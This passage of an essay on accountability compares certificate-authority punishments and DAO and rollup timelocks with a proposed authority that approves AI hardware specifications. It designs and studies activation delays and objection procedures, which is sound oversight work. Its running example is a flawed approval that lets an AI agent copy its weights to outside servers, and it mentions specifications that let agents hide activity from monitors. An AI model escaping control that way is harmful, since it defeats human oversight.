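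AI approvals differ most from web certificates in their running costs. Liability costs little to administer when little goes wrong, because courts handle only the cases in which someone has been harmed. Reviewing every entry in advance would be infeasible on the web, but an authority with only a few approvals a month could afford it. The greater burden would fall on developers with sound programs, who would have to wait for the review.

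## What happened to certificate authorities that were caught

On the web, browser makers do most of the punishing, because each decides which CAs its software trusts. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) sets out Chrome's rule that a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of trusting it. Under this rule, Google can stop trusting a CA without proving a crime or finding a victim.

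Logging itself depends on browsers' power over CAs. Educated Guesswork explains that CAs had little reason to adopt it voluntarily. It gave them extra work and didn't protect their customers, since an attacker could still get a certificate from another CA. They adopted it because Chrome was going to require it.

*Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* complains that browsers either trust a CA fully or don't trust it at all, which makes the rules hard to enforce. That is slightly too strong, because browser makers have used or proposed some intermediate penalties:

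- making one CA log all its certificates when others don't have to
- shortening the time for which its certificates are valid
- rejecting its new certificates after a set date but still accepting older ones

The last of these usually ends the CA's business as well, but its customers get time to leave.

### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

For about six years, from April 2009 to September 2015, Symantec's staff signed test certificates for web addresses that belonged to other people or to nobody, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*. In January 2015, Chrome began requiring extended validation (EV) certificates, for which a CA also checks the customer's identity, to be logged. Within nine months, Google found Symantec's precertificate for google.com in the logs.

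Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates affecting five organisations. Google's staff then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work", according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015). Symantec's second audit found another 164, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Symantec fired three employees, and Google required it to log every new certificate from June 1, 2016.

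A second scandal began on January 19, 2017, with a post on a Mozilla mailing list. *The start of the end for Symantec cert trust on Google's Chrome* (2017) credits Ayer, who later caught the delay at Sabre, with finding 108 improper certificates. The scandal centred on CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to issue certificates in its name. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

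Investigators confirmed 127 bad certificates. In March, Google put the number at 30,000 or more, but that figure seems to cover every certificate Symantec's four partners had issued. Symantec couldn't vouch for the checks behind those certificates, but nobody had shown that most of the certificates were false.

Google first proposed cutting the accepted lifetime of Symantec's certificates in steps, from 33 months to nine. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set the final schedule, under which Chrome would reject any certificate that Symantec's old systems issued after December 1, 2017, and stop accepting all their earlier certificates by October 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of building new systems.

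The record suggests negligence rather than malice. The first penalty doesn't seem to have reformed Symantec, which issued six more test certificates around March 2016 and didn't notice CrossCert's errors until outsiders did. But compulsory logging probably made the second scandal easier to uncover.

### WoSign and StartCom, 2016

WoSign, a Chinese CA, broke the rules on purpose. CAs were supposed to stop using SHA-1, an ageing hash function, in new certificates from January 1, 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date, which the CA writes itself. Some companies with old payment terminals still needed SHA-1, so a CA could win their business by signing a certificate in 2016 and dating it December 2015.

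Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* shows how investigators worked out what had happened. WoSign's staff normally approved certificates of this type by hand during office hours, with fewer approvals at lunchtime. But 62 certificates were dated Sunday, December 20, 2015, at times spread across the day and night.

Six of the 62 also contained SCTs, which WoSign had needed to get Chrome's special display for EV certificates. The logs' timestamps in those SCTs were 10 to 28 days later than the certificates' start dates. No other WoSign EV certificate with SCTs had a gap of more than 51 hours. WoSign blamed a bug for the six and insisted that nearly all the others were genuine. It later admitted backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group.

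Those certificates had contained the proof since January, but the investigation started only on August 17, when GitHub, a site where programmers share code, complained to Google about an unrelated mistake. The mistake dated from June 2015, when a customer who controlled only his own page on GitHub got a certificate for github.com itself. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* reports that WoSign noticed and revoked the certificate the next day, but didn't tell Mozilla and took two months to fix the flaw.

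Investigators also found that WoSign had secretly bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, which then issued backdated certificates too. Google's *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) says that WoSign acted "knowingly and intentionally" and that managers at both companies tried to mislead browser makers about the purchase. Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting certificates that either company issued after October 21, 2016. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) scheduled both companies' complete removal from Firefox for January 2018.

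### A cut-off date that the CA can't fake

Mozilla's cut-off was vulnerable because it relied on certificate start dates, which WoSign had just falsified. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) tried to compensate by threatening to drop both companies from Firefox immediately and permanently if anyone discovered more backdating.

Chrome now uses the logs' timestamps instead. It rejects a certificate from a punished CA if the certificate's earliest SCT is later than the cut-off. To get around this, the CA needs only one log operator willing to backdate an SCT, since Chrome checks only the earliest.

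Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, explains how a monitor would catch the operator backdating an entry. Each log entry carries a timestamp. If an entry dated October appears in the log in December, the operator either broke its promise to publish on time or invented the date. So an operator can't safely backdate an entry by more than the maximum merge delay.

The cut-off can also be in the past. If a thief stole a CA's key on May 10, browsers could reject the CA's certificates logged from that day on and keep accepting its older ones.

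### Entrust and the cases since

Entrust lost Chrome's trust after what Google, in a notice dated June 27, 2024, described as six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, rather than after a single scandal. The evidence came from public incident reports, in which certificate authorities have to explain their own mistakes. Google questioned Entrust's competence, reliability and integrity, but didn't accuse it of forging anything.

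Chrome rejected Entrust certificates logged after November 11, 2024. According to SSL2BUY, a reseller, Entrust then stopped acting as a root CA, the kind that browsers trust directly, and relied on another company, SSL.com, for that role. Google might trust Entrust again if the company showed genuine change, according to Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*.

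Punishing a CA for problems it reported itself could lead other CAs to report less. Google reduces that risk by also judging how a CA responds to its mistakes. But a CA that can't fix its problems still has a reason not to report them.

On May 30, 2025, Google announced the same penalty for Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary), with a cut-off of July 31. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) again cites compliance failures and broken commitments, this time mostly from the previous year.

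The most recent case was much more urgent. On October 17, 2026, a security researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian CA, had generated eight of its signing keys with almost no randomness, so outsiders could easily work out the private keys. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) reports that Chrome blocked those keys without users having to update or restart their browsers. eMudhra initially estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

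eMudhra soon announced that it was leaving the global web certificate business. Google still wasn't satisfied with its answers about how it handled keys, and Google's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) sets a log-based cut-off for its remaining certificates. The fault looks like negligence, though a thief could have exploited it as easily as a researcher.

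When Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 became public in September 2025, Chrome, Firefox and Apple already didn't trust Fina, so the decision whether to withdraw trust was mainly up to Microsoft. Google noted in its 2017 proposal that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced changes in trust in advance. Removing a CA quietly can protect users, but it does little to warn other CAs.

### Has exposure improved behaviour?

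Exposure has clearly led to punishment, and sometimes to a fix for the problem. After the CrossCert affair, Symantec shut down its whole partner programme, a reaction that Mozilla called "swift and comprehensive".

It is much harder to show that punishing one CA makes others more careful. WoSign issued improper test certificates in November 2015, weeks after Google penalised Symantec for doing the same, and began backdating certificates soon afterwards. Entrust's six bad years started in about 2018, as Chrome was finishing its removal of trust in Symantec. But these are all cases in which deterrence failed, and there would be no notice about a CA that read about Symantec and tightened its own controls.

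A better test would compare the rate of misissuance before and after logging became compulsory. The number of known cases can't show that rate, because it depends on how hard people look. Symantec's count of test certificates rose from 23 to more than 2,600 in a few weeks, although the certificates already existed. A log that exposed old mistakes could make CAs appear to be getting worse while they were improving.

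Software can measure one kind of error by scanning certificates for broken formatting, but a scan misses well-formatted forgeries, which matter most. Some CAs still get simple things wrong. *cas are issuing broken certificates again*, on the agwa.name blog, describes CAs that put signed certificate timestamps from the wrong logs in their certificates, even though browser makers publish lists of the right logs.

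Chrome required logging for EV certificates in January 2015 and for Symantec's other certificates in June 2016. Researchers might be able to measure the effect of logging by testing whether each group improved when its own deadline arrived. They would need a good sample of certificates from before each deadline, but unlogged certificates are the ones most likely to be missing from it.

Even a clear improvement could have other causes. Many CAs now run software that checks a certificate before they sign it. A few highly automated CAs issue most certificates, so there are fewer chances for clerical errors. Removing WoSign also prevented it from issuing more bad certificates that browsers would accept, whether or not the removal deterred other CAs.

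The record could also understate deterrence, because it doesn't include attacks that people decided against. An intelligence agency might have considered forcing a CA to sign a false certificate and dropped the idea because of the logs, and nobody outside the agency would know.

Evidence from outside the web suggests that publishing records is not enough without people who investigate them and can act on what they find. Hicks cites a study by Ferry and Eckersley, which found that accountability weakened at English local councils after the government ended formal audits and required the councils to publish datasets. Certificate logs had an advantage because Google and Mozilla employed people to investigate CAs and could act on their findings.

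### Large CAs and their customers

A very large CA might escape punishment because too many sites depend on it. Symantec accounted for over 30% of valid certificates in January 2015. It accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox, although Google warned that this figure overstated the likely disruption. If Chrome had stopped trusting Symantec overnight, users would have seen so many warnings that they might have learned to ignore them. Many people would also have blamed Chrome if it had acted alone.

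Browser makers dropped Symantec anyway, but they gave it more time than smaller CAs. The starting points in this table differ, because some cases began with one report and others built up over years:

| CA | Starting point | Cut-off for new certificates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom | GitHub's complaint, August 17, 2016 | October 21, 2016 | 65 |
| Symantec | Public report, January 19, 2017 | December 1, 2017 | 316 |
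| Entrust | Google's announcement, June 27, 2024 | November 11, 2024 | 137 |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Google's announcement, May 30, 2025 | July 31, 2025 | 62 |
| eMudhra's eight weak keys | Researcher's report, October 17, 2026 | By October 20, 2026 | 3 at most |

Some of Symantec's existing certificates worked until October 2018, 21 months after the report. Besides size, the reasons for the differences included WoSign's lies and the immediate danger from eMudhra's keys.

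Symantec also got better terms. Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes a first plan from Google that looked likely to paralyse the company. Google softened it after Symantec agreed to hand its operations to another CA. Mozilla could have acted sooner, but Gerv (2017), writing for Mozilla, warned that this would mean "leading on compatibility risk", with Firefox users the first to find that sites had stopped working.

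Much of the harm from these penalties falls on people who did nothing wrong. In the discussion of Google's proposal, one site owner complained that the action against StartCom had destroyed his sites, and that StartCom's certificates had cost less than a tenth of what the big American CAs charged. Another participant replied that you can't trust anything from a CA that has proved untrustworthy, and that customers should blame the CA.

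Browsers would find it harder to stop trusting a CA even larger than Symantec. According to crt.sh, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt had issued 47% of unexpired precertificates as of September 2025. Sites that renew automatically might be able to switch to other CAs within weeks, but only if those CAs could handle the extra demand.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on December 3, says Chrome will stop trusting a whole class of CA keys on March 15, 2027, because of emerging cryptographic attacks. Site owners have 102 days from publication to replace any certificate that depends on one of these keys. The CAs concerned haven't necessarily done anything wrong, but the plan shows how much disruption a browser maker will accept when customers can go elsewhere.

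### When there is only one authority

When Chrome stopped trusting Entrust, Google could send Entrust's customers to "one of the many other CAs". A sole signing authority for AI hardware would have no replacement. If its overseers discovered that an official had sold an approval, they could tell every chip to reject the authority's signature, but then nobody could approve new specifications. If the chips also stopped accepting old approvals, data centres would shut down.

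The overseers might reasonably decide to keep the authority, and its officials could predict this. If there is an 80% chance that someone exposes a bad approval, but only a 10% chance that the overseers then carry out their threat, the chance of punishment is 8%. With the earlier penalty of $200,000, the expected loss is $16,000, much too little to deter an official from taking a $50,000 bribe.

One solution is to have several authorities. But if any one of them could approve a specification, developers would go to the most lenient. The web already has this weakness, since any trusted CA can sign a certificate for almost any site. Requiring signatures from two out of three authorities would avoid this weakness. If the overseers then dropped one authority, the other two could still approve specifications together.

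Another option is to replace the people and keep the service running, much as DigiCert took over from Symantec. A quick handover would require chips that recognise a standby organisation's key from the start, and standby staff with enough practice to take over. The overseers could also dismiss or prosecute the official responsible, which is a more believable threat than shutting down the whole authority.

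A log-based cut-off would also be less disruptive than removing the authority completely. Chips could reject everything the authority logged after a certain date but keep running programs under earlier approvals, so data centres would stay open while the overseers found a replacement. The overseers would still have to revoke Approval 217 separately if it was older than the cut-off, and recheck the authority's other approvals. At a few approvals a month, rechecking them would be far easier than rechecking 30,000 certificates.

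A bad authority is punished only if someone with the power to punish it is willing to do so. A browser maker has a reason to punish a bad certificate authority because its own users are the potential victims. A chip maker would have more of a conflict of interest, since its biggest customers would be the AI developers who benefit from lenient approvals. If a group of states controlled the list of trusted keys instead, a member with a veto could protect an authority that had done it a favour.

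## How a wait between logging and activation works

An activation delay works before anyone can use a bad approval, whereas punishment comes only after someone has used it. The log publishes an approval as soon as the authority signs it, but devices refuse it for D days after that. During that time people can read it and, in most versions, stop it. CT has no such wait, because websites need certificates in seconds.

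### From signature to activation

With a 14-day wait, Approval 217 would go through these steps:

1. The authority signs the full specification, and the log publishes it on a Tuesday morning.
2. Independent mirrors copy the entry and sign a dated root that covers it. The wait starts from that date.
3. Monitors download the entry, and reviewers study it.
4. On Friday, a reviewer realises that the "maintenance transfers" clause lets an agent copy itself anywhere. She files an objection, which also goes into the log.
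5. By the following Friday, whoever has the power to decide has upheld the objection, and the news has reached every device.
6. On the Tuesday after that, when the wait ends, devices check whether an objection stands. One does, so they never accept the approval.

The wait has to start at publication. If it started at signature, the authority could sign in secret, keep the approval for two weeks and publish it on the day it became usable.

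The noticing time, N, and the blocking time, R, both now run during the wait, so the exposure window is

W = max(0, N + R − D)

With N at three days and R at seven, different waits give these results:

| Wait, D | Exposure window, W |
|---|---|
| None | 10 days |
| 7 days | 3 days |
| 9 days | 1 day |
| 10 days or more | None |

Nobody can use the bad approval if N + R is no greater than D. A wait that falls slightly short may achieve nothing, because the agent needs only 13 minutes to copy its weights, and cutting its window from ten days to one wouldn't stop it. If the harm instead builds up gradually, each extra day of waiting prevents a day of harm. No wait is long enough if nobody understands the entry. Even a 90-day wait would have run out before anyone reported Fina's longest-lasting certificate for 1.1.1.1.

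With a wait, devices can refuse an approval until they receive a fresh statement that no objection stands, so a withdrawal no longer has to reach the slowest device in time. Communication delays then hold up good approvals instead of letting bad ones through. If an objection also pauses the wait until somebody rules on it, R shrinks to the time it takes to file the objection. With an hour for filing, a wait of three days and one hour would have been enough to stop Approval 217.

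The wait also works against a signer who expects a bad approval to make her company too powerful for the courts to hold accountable, because the evidence against her comes out before the approval gives anyone that power.

### What a device needs to know

A device first needs evidence of when the log published the entry. This can come from an inclusion proof that leads to an old root. If the mirrors signed a root on June 2, and the proof connects Approval 217 to that root, the approval must have been in the log by June 2. A date written by the authority is no use, because the authority can backdate it, as WoSign did with certificates. To fake the approval's age in the log, the authority would have to persuade the mirrors to sign a false date. Devices could make that harder by requiring signatures from several mirrors in different countries.

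Alternatively, a device could time the wait itself, starting when it first receives the entry. It then wouldn't have to rely on anyone else's dates, but a new chip couldn't run anything until the whole wait had passed.

The chip also needs to know today's date. An owner may try to turn its clock back to avoid a withdrawal, or set it forward to use a bad approval early, so the chip shouldn't take the time from the owner's computers. It could use the date on the newest root that the mirrors have signed. The owner can hide newer roots from the chip, but that only makes him wait longer, and he can't forge a root with a future date.

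It is harder for the chip to confirm that no objection has been logged, because a log can supply a short proof that an entry exists but not that one is missing. The mirrors could instead sign a list of all pending approvals and any objections to them. With only a few approvals a month, the list would be short. The owner might try to replay a list he saved before the objection, so the chip can send the mirrors a new random number and reject any signed reply that doesn't include it.

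If a device is offline when the wait ends, it should leave the new approval inactive and keep using the specifications it already accepts. Unplugging the cable therefore doesn't help an owner who wants to use Approval 217. This also limits the damage from a network failure, because a hospital can't use the newest approval but its existing systems keep running. Staff at an isolated data centre could carry the chip's random number out on a memory stick and bring the mirrors' replies back. Once a device has accepted an approval, however, unplugging the cable can help the owner again.

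The scheme fails if someone can change the device's rules without waiting. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened at UPCX, a cryptocurrency project that made withdrawals wait seven days. On April 1, 2025, an attacker who had taken over an administrator's account rewrote the withdrawal software to skip the wait and took 18.4 million tokens, worth about $70 million. A chip maker that could install new firmware immediately would create the same weakness, so firmware updates would also have to be logged and delayed.

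### Who can stop an approval

Much of the practical experience with waits comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run financial software on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. People who hold a DAO's tokens vote on changes to the software, and a program called a timelock can hold an approved change for a fixed period before carrying it out. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 large DAOs, 24 of which vote on the blockchain itself. Nine of those 24 had no delay after a vote, and the others waited between one and three days.

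A delay can help DAO users even if nobody has a veto, because anyone who dislikes a change can take their money out before it happens. People have no similar way to avoid the effects of an AI agent copying itself. A delay without a veto would give cloud companies time to block transfers from the controlled data centres and give an honest authority time to change its mind, but it would not stop a corrupt authority.

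Giving one party a veto is quick and simple. Pahari and colleagues count ten attempts to take over DAOs by acquiring tokens. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party had the power to veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Yuan Finance, though, a party with a veto let the malicious proposal through. At Venus, a single party cancelled a proposal to seize the treasury, even though the proposal had won a majority of the votes. That was probably the right decision, but the same power could have blocked a good proposal.

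Sharing the power among several reviewers raises the question of how many must object. Suppose there are five, each with a 70% chance of objecting to a bad approval and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Objections needed to block | Bad approvals that get through | Good approvals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.2% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 3% | 2% |
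| 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.1% |

Real reviewers often make the same mistakes, so more bad approvals would get through than the table suggests. But the table still shows why requiring a majority of reviewers to object is probably a poor choice when a single bad approval could be catastrophic.

A court can consider the reasons for an objection instead of counting objectors. A few DAOs hold their votes off the blockchain and then let anyone put down a deposit and report the result. Anyone else can put down a deposit to challenge the report. A "court" of people who hold another project's tokens then decides the dispute, and the losing side forfeits its deposit. Pahari and colleagues point out that this makes the DAO depend on outsiders, although outsiders have less to gain from a dishonest ruling.

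For AI approvals, the court might be a panel of engineers and lawyers from outside the authority. The rules would have to specify whether the wait continues while the panel deliberates. If it did, the authority could answer questions slowly until the wait ran out. A reasonable compromise is to let any one reviewer pause the wait for a limited time and let the panel block an approval permanently. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar veto, which prolongs a vote so that others have time to respond.

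### Beanstalk's 24-hour wait

Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a digital currency called Bean, lost its money despite requiring a wait. Its emergency procedure allowed a proposal to be carried out once it was 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes.

According to Stephens's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, an attacker deposited enough Beans on April 16, 2022, to submit two proposals to Beanstalk. One would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. The other would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, but nobody could tell this by reading it, because the transfer depended on a program at an address that was still empty. The attacker had worked out the address in advance and put the program there only at the last moment.

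The theft took place at 12:24 UTC the next day, in a single transaction. The attacker borrowed more than $1 billion using a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. The attacker deposited the money in Beanstalk to get almost 80% of the votes, then triggered the emergency procedure, emptied the accounts and repaid the loan. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million of users' assets. Feichtinger and colleagues put the total damage at about $182 million.

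Halborn, a security company, says the wait was meant to give people a chance to prevent such attacks. In Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the developers recall that they saw the proposal and "thought it was very strange" but didn't realise that an attack was in progress, so Halborn's statement that it "apparently went unnoticed" isn't quite right. The developers shut down the voting system soon after the theft and could presumably have done so the day before, so R would have been short, but N was longer than the 24-hour wait.

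Beanstalk made two mistakes that an AI authority could repeat. The first was to let people propose something that reviewers couldn't read. Publishing the program in advance would have helped, but the attacker might still have been able to change it later. In May 2023, an attacker persuaded Tornado Cash, another DAO, to approve a program that looked like an earlier, harmless one, and then destroyed it and put a malicious one in its place. Such opportunities are rare. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) checked about 120,000 addresses that DAO proposals referred to and found 1,172 with unpublished code and 140 created with the technique that the Beanstalk attacker used.

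An AI approval could have the same flaw if it defined maintenance transfers as "those on the current list" and the list was on a website the authority could edit. To prevent this, the log should contain the whole specification, including anything it refers to, and devices should check that the specification's hash matches the one in the log.

The second mistake was to put the wait before the decision. The malicious proposal had little support during its 24 hours in public, then passed and took effect in the same instant. In *Hack Analysis*, gmhacker.eth blames the lack of a delay between voting and execution. If an AI approval needed signatures from five states, the wait should start only when all five have signed. Otherwise reviewers might ignore a draft with two signatures, and the other three could arrive on the last day of the wait.

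A 24-hour wait can work when the danger is easy to recognise. Radar Digital's *Sovryn blocks seven withdrawals after attacks on DeFi protocol* reports that Sovryn, another blockchain finance service, used its 24-hour wait to block seven suspicious withdrawals in 2026. But spotting a strange withdrawal takes much less time than understanding a strange program.

### Why optimistic rollups wait about a week

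An optimistic rollup handles transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain, where they are cheaper, and regularly reports the resulting balances to Ethereum. It is called "optimistic" because Ethereum accepts each report unless somebody proves it wrong. The person who submits a report puts down a deposit. Anyone can redo the calculation and, if the answer differs, put down a deposit and challenge the report. In the most common design, the two sides take turns narrowing their disagreement to a single step, which Ethereum then calculates. The loser forfeits their deposit. Users can't withdraw money based on a report until its challenge period ends.

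The challenge period has traditionally been seven days, though redoing the calculation takes far less time. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, by the rollup-rating site L2BEAT, explains that the period is this long mainly in case someone suppresses the challenge. If whoever controlled most of Ethereum's voting power refused to record a challenge, L2BEAT roughly estimates that it would take one day to detect the censorship, five to agree on and install a new version of Ethereum that expels the censors, and one to complete the challenge. One reader replied that Ethereum's users had taken nearly a month to agree on such a change after a famous theft in 2016.

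L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum wait to five days for rollups that still rely partly on trusted people. That allows one day to outbid an attacker who is paying to keep a challenge out, and four to recover from a network failure. L2BEAT estimates that a challenger offering a fee of about $14 million could get a message recorded within a day against an attacker willing to spend $100 billion. The minimum for fully decentralised rollups is still seven days.

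An AI authority's wait would also have to allow for people who try to suppress objections. A government could detain a reviewer or get a court order against her, and a hacker could disable the server that accepts objections. Several mirrors in different countries should therefore be able to record an objection, so that blocking one mirror doesn't suppress it.

Many rollups also give each side in a dispute its own clock, as in chess, which runs only while that side has to move. Under this rule, an authority that took a week to answer a reviewer's question would use up its own time, not hers. But an attacker who can delay messages can still run down the honest side's clock. A full dispute takes about 70 moves, 35 of them by the honest side, so delaying each of those by five hours would use up more than seven days.

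Even an ordinary timer can end a wait too early. The challenge period on Arbitrum One, a large rollup, lasted six days and eight hours instead of the intended seven days. Arbitrum measured the period in Ethereum blocks and assumed that a new one appeared every 13 seconds, but Ethereum had since sped up to one every 12. A chip that measured the wait by counting its own calculations would also end it early if its owner ran the chip faster.

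In principle, a rollup needs only one honest checker, because a correct challenge wins no matter how many people dispute it. But *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the checker must also be paying attention, and proposes random tests of whether they are. An AI authority's overseers could test reviewers by occasionally publishing a specification with a deliberate flaw. If every reviewer missed the flaw, the overseers would have to block the specification themselves before the wait ended.

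The checker also needs money. *Fraud proofs war* (Donno, 2024) describes exhaustion attacks, in which a dishonest party starts so many disputes that the defenders can't keep paying deposits. Base, another large rollup, gives this as a reason for replacing its old system, in which a false report could become final if nobody could fund the challenge. Under its new design, a report can become final after one day if it comes with two different kinds of evidence that the calculation is right, and after five days with only one.

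The number of successful challenges on a rollup is weak evidence of how well the wait works. A rollup that goes years without one may have honest operators, dishonest operators who are afraid of losing their deposits, or checkers who have stopped looking. L2BEAT notes that rollups in its five-day category may have another protection besides the challenge period, a security council that can change the software immediately. Such a council could rescue users if the checkers failed, but it could also do what the attacker did at UPCX.

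### Abusing the wait

A developer could file false objections to hold up a competitor's approval. Rollups discourage this with deposits. According to *Hollow Victory* (2025), a challenger who loses pays the deposit to the person they accused. If a false objection is worth B to the competitor, the deposit is K and the panel rejects false objections with probability q, filing one doesn't pay as long as

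q × K > B

But a deposit can also deter honest reviewers, who won't always convince the panel. If a reviewer thinks she has a 60% chance of winning and could lose a deposit of 100, she needs a reward of at least 67 to break even on average. It would be better for the panel to keep the deposit only if it found the objection baseless, not merely unconvincing. The panel could also suspend anyone who repeatedly filed baseless objections, and limiting the length of each pause would reduce the damage they could do.

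A corrupt authority might arrange an objection to its own approval. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) describes a related trick for rollups that allow only one winning challenge. Someone planning a fraud knows about it before anyone else, so they can prepare their own challenge and submit it first. An AI authority could have a friend file a weak objection to Approval 217, wait for the panel to reject it, and then say the matter was closed. To prevent this, the rules should let other reviewers object on different grounds after a rejection.

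An attacker can hide a bad approval in a flood of entries. In 2023, an attacker submitted more than 20 worthless proposals over two months to Synthetify, a neglected DAO that gave its members seven days to vote on each. Nobody else voted, so the attacker knew that nobody was watching and used the next proposal to take the DAO's funds. If one team of reviewers needs three days for each AI specification, 20 published on the same morning would take them 60 days, and they would finish only three during a ten-day wait. The authority should therefore limit how many approvals can be pending at once. Any others would queue, and their waiting periods would start only when they reached the front.

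Attackers can also wear people down by trying again. Pahari and colleagues describe three malicious proposals at the DAO Compound in 2024. Fewer people voted against each one than against the one before, perhaps because they expected it to fail as well. The third passed after 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. Three DAOs in the study guard against late surges by extending voting by two days if a proposal reaches the minimum number of votes late. The wait for AI approvals should similarly be extended by several days if an objection is withdrawn late. Otherwise, if a reviewer gave in to threats and withdrew her objection an hour before the deadline, others who had relied on it would have no time to file their own.

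An authority could also log approvals long before anyone needed them, let the waits run out while nobody had much reason to examine them, and use one a year later. Reviewers might have passed a loose clause because no AI system at the time could exploit it. The simplest countermeasure is an expiry date. An approval could lapse if no developer used it within, say, 30 days of the end of the wait, and the authority would have to log it again and start a new wait. Beanstalk's ordinary procedure had an expiry check of this kind. A developer could get around this rule by running one trivial program under the approval, so approvals in use should also expire eventually. The authority could log each renewal early enough for its wait to finish before the old approval expired.

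### Disputes that a computer can't settle

Rollups can settle disputes more reliably than an AI authority can, because their disputes are about arithmetic. Every computer that follows the rules gets the same answer, and Ethereum can check the disputed step. A reviewer who thinks an AI specification is dangerous, however, may be right and still fail to persuade the panel.

Some objections to specifications could work more like rollup challenges. To show that Approval 217 breaks the authority's rule against copying weights to outside servers, a reviewer could write a short program that sends the weights to a rented server and labels the transfer as maintenance, and prove that the program satisfies the new specification. A device could check the proof mechanically. If the rule were also in mathematical form, the device could check that the program broke it, and then block the approval without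 waiting for a panel. The outcome wouldn't depend on the reviewer's fame or connections, or on a vote.

This works only when an approval conflicts with an existing written rule. The authority might reply that it meant to relax the rule because developers need to move models between data centres. Or the specification might allow something that nobody had thought to prohibit, such as a new way for an agent to hide its activity from the people monitoring it. In those cases the panel has to estimate how likely the harm is and decide whether the benefits justify it. Its members may still disagree after weeks of study, and they will sometimes let a dangerous approval through.

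## How long to wait, and what to do about urgent approvals

A longer wait gives reviewers more time to find a flaw, but it also delays every sound approval. A ten-day wait stops Approval 217 because its flaw takes exactly three days to notice and seven to block. Whoever sets the wait for real approvals has to do so without knowing how long the next flaw will take to notice and block.

### Weighing delay against harm

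Suppose that reviewers together find a noticeable flaw at a rate of Λ (capital lambda) per day. Five reviewers who work independently, each at a rate of 0.1, give Λ = 0.5, and on average the first of them finds the flaw after two days. The chance that nobody has found it after t days is e^(−Λt). Suppose also that a share q of flaws would escape these reviewers however long they had, and that blocking an approval takes R days. Someone then has to notice the flaw in the first D − R days of a wait of D days, so

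chance of stopping a bad approval = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−Λ(D − R)))

In this example, Λ = 0.5, q = 0.1 and R = 1. R can be this short because devices check for objections before accepting an approval.

| Wait, D | Chance of stopping a bad approval |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 57% |
| 7 days | 86% |
| 14 days | 90% |
| 30 days | 90% |

After two weeks, almost all the remaining risk comes from flaws that these reviewers can't see, and waiting longer won't help them find those flaws. Hiring more people with the same training raises Λ but doesn't change q. Hiring someone who thinks differently, such as a security engineer used to breaking into systems, might lower q.

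To choose D, let a be the chance that an approval is bad, L the loss if it takes effect, and c the cost of each day's wait. One more day is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected harm than it costs:

aL(1 − q)Λe^(−Λ(D − R)) > c

The best wait, D*, is where the two sides are equal:

D* = R + (1/Λ) ln(aL(1 − q)Λ/c)

If there is a 1% chance of a loss of 100,000, the expected loss aL is 1,000. If each day of waiting costs c = 10, the best wait D* is 1 + 2 × ln 45, or about 8.6 days. A bad approval still has a 12% chance of getting through, made up of a 10% chance (q) that it is never detected and a 2% chance that it is detected too late. Extending the wait to 30 days would cost another 214 and reduce expected harm by at most 20. Halving q would reduce it by about 50.

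### Where the model strains

The formula assumes that a flaw nobody has found yet is equally likely to turn up on any day. But reviewers have to read for a while before they find anything, and after a month without a result they have probably moved on. They may also put off reading if they know the wait is long, so lengthening the wait could lower Λ.

Discovery times in software don't fit a constant rate well. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a survey of malicious software packages, found that they were available for 209 days on average before anyone publicly reported them. The median was 67 days, whereas a constant rate with the same average would give a median of 145. A few very slow discoveries, including one that took 1,216 days, pulled up the average. Fina's 99-day certificate fits the same pattern.

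Such a "heavy tail" matters most when the harm is large. Suppose the chance that nobody has found a noticeable flaw after t days is 1.4/(1.4 + t) instead of e^(−0.5t). Under both formulas, reviewers find half the noticeable flaws within about 1.4 days, so it would be hard to distinguish them in a short trial. With the original costs, the best wait rises only from 8.6 days to about 11. But if the expected harm is 1,000 times greater, the best wait is 22 days under the constant-rate formula and almost a year under the heavy-tailed one.

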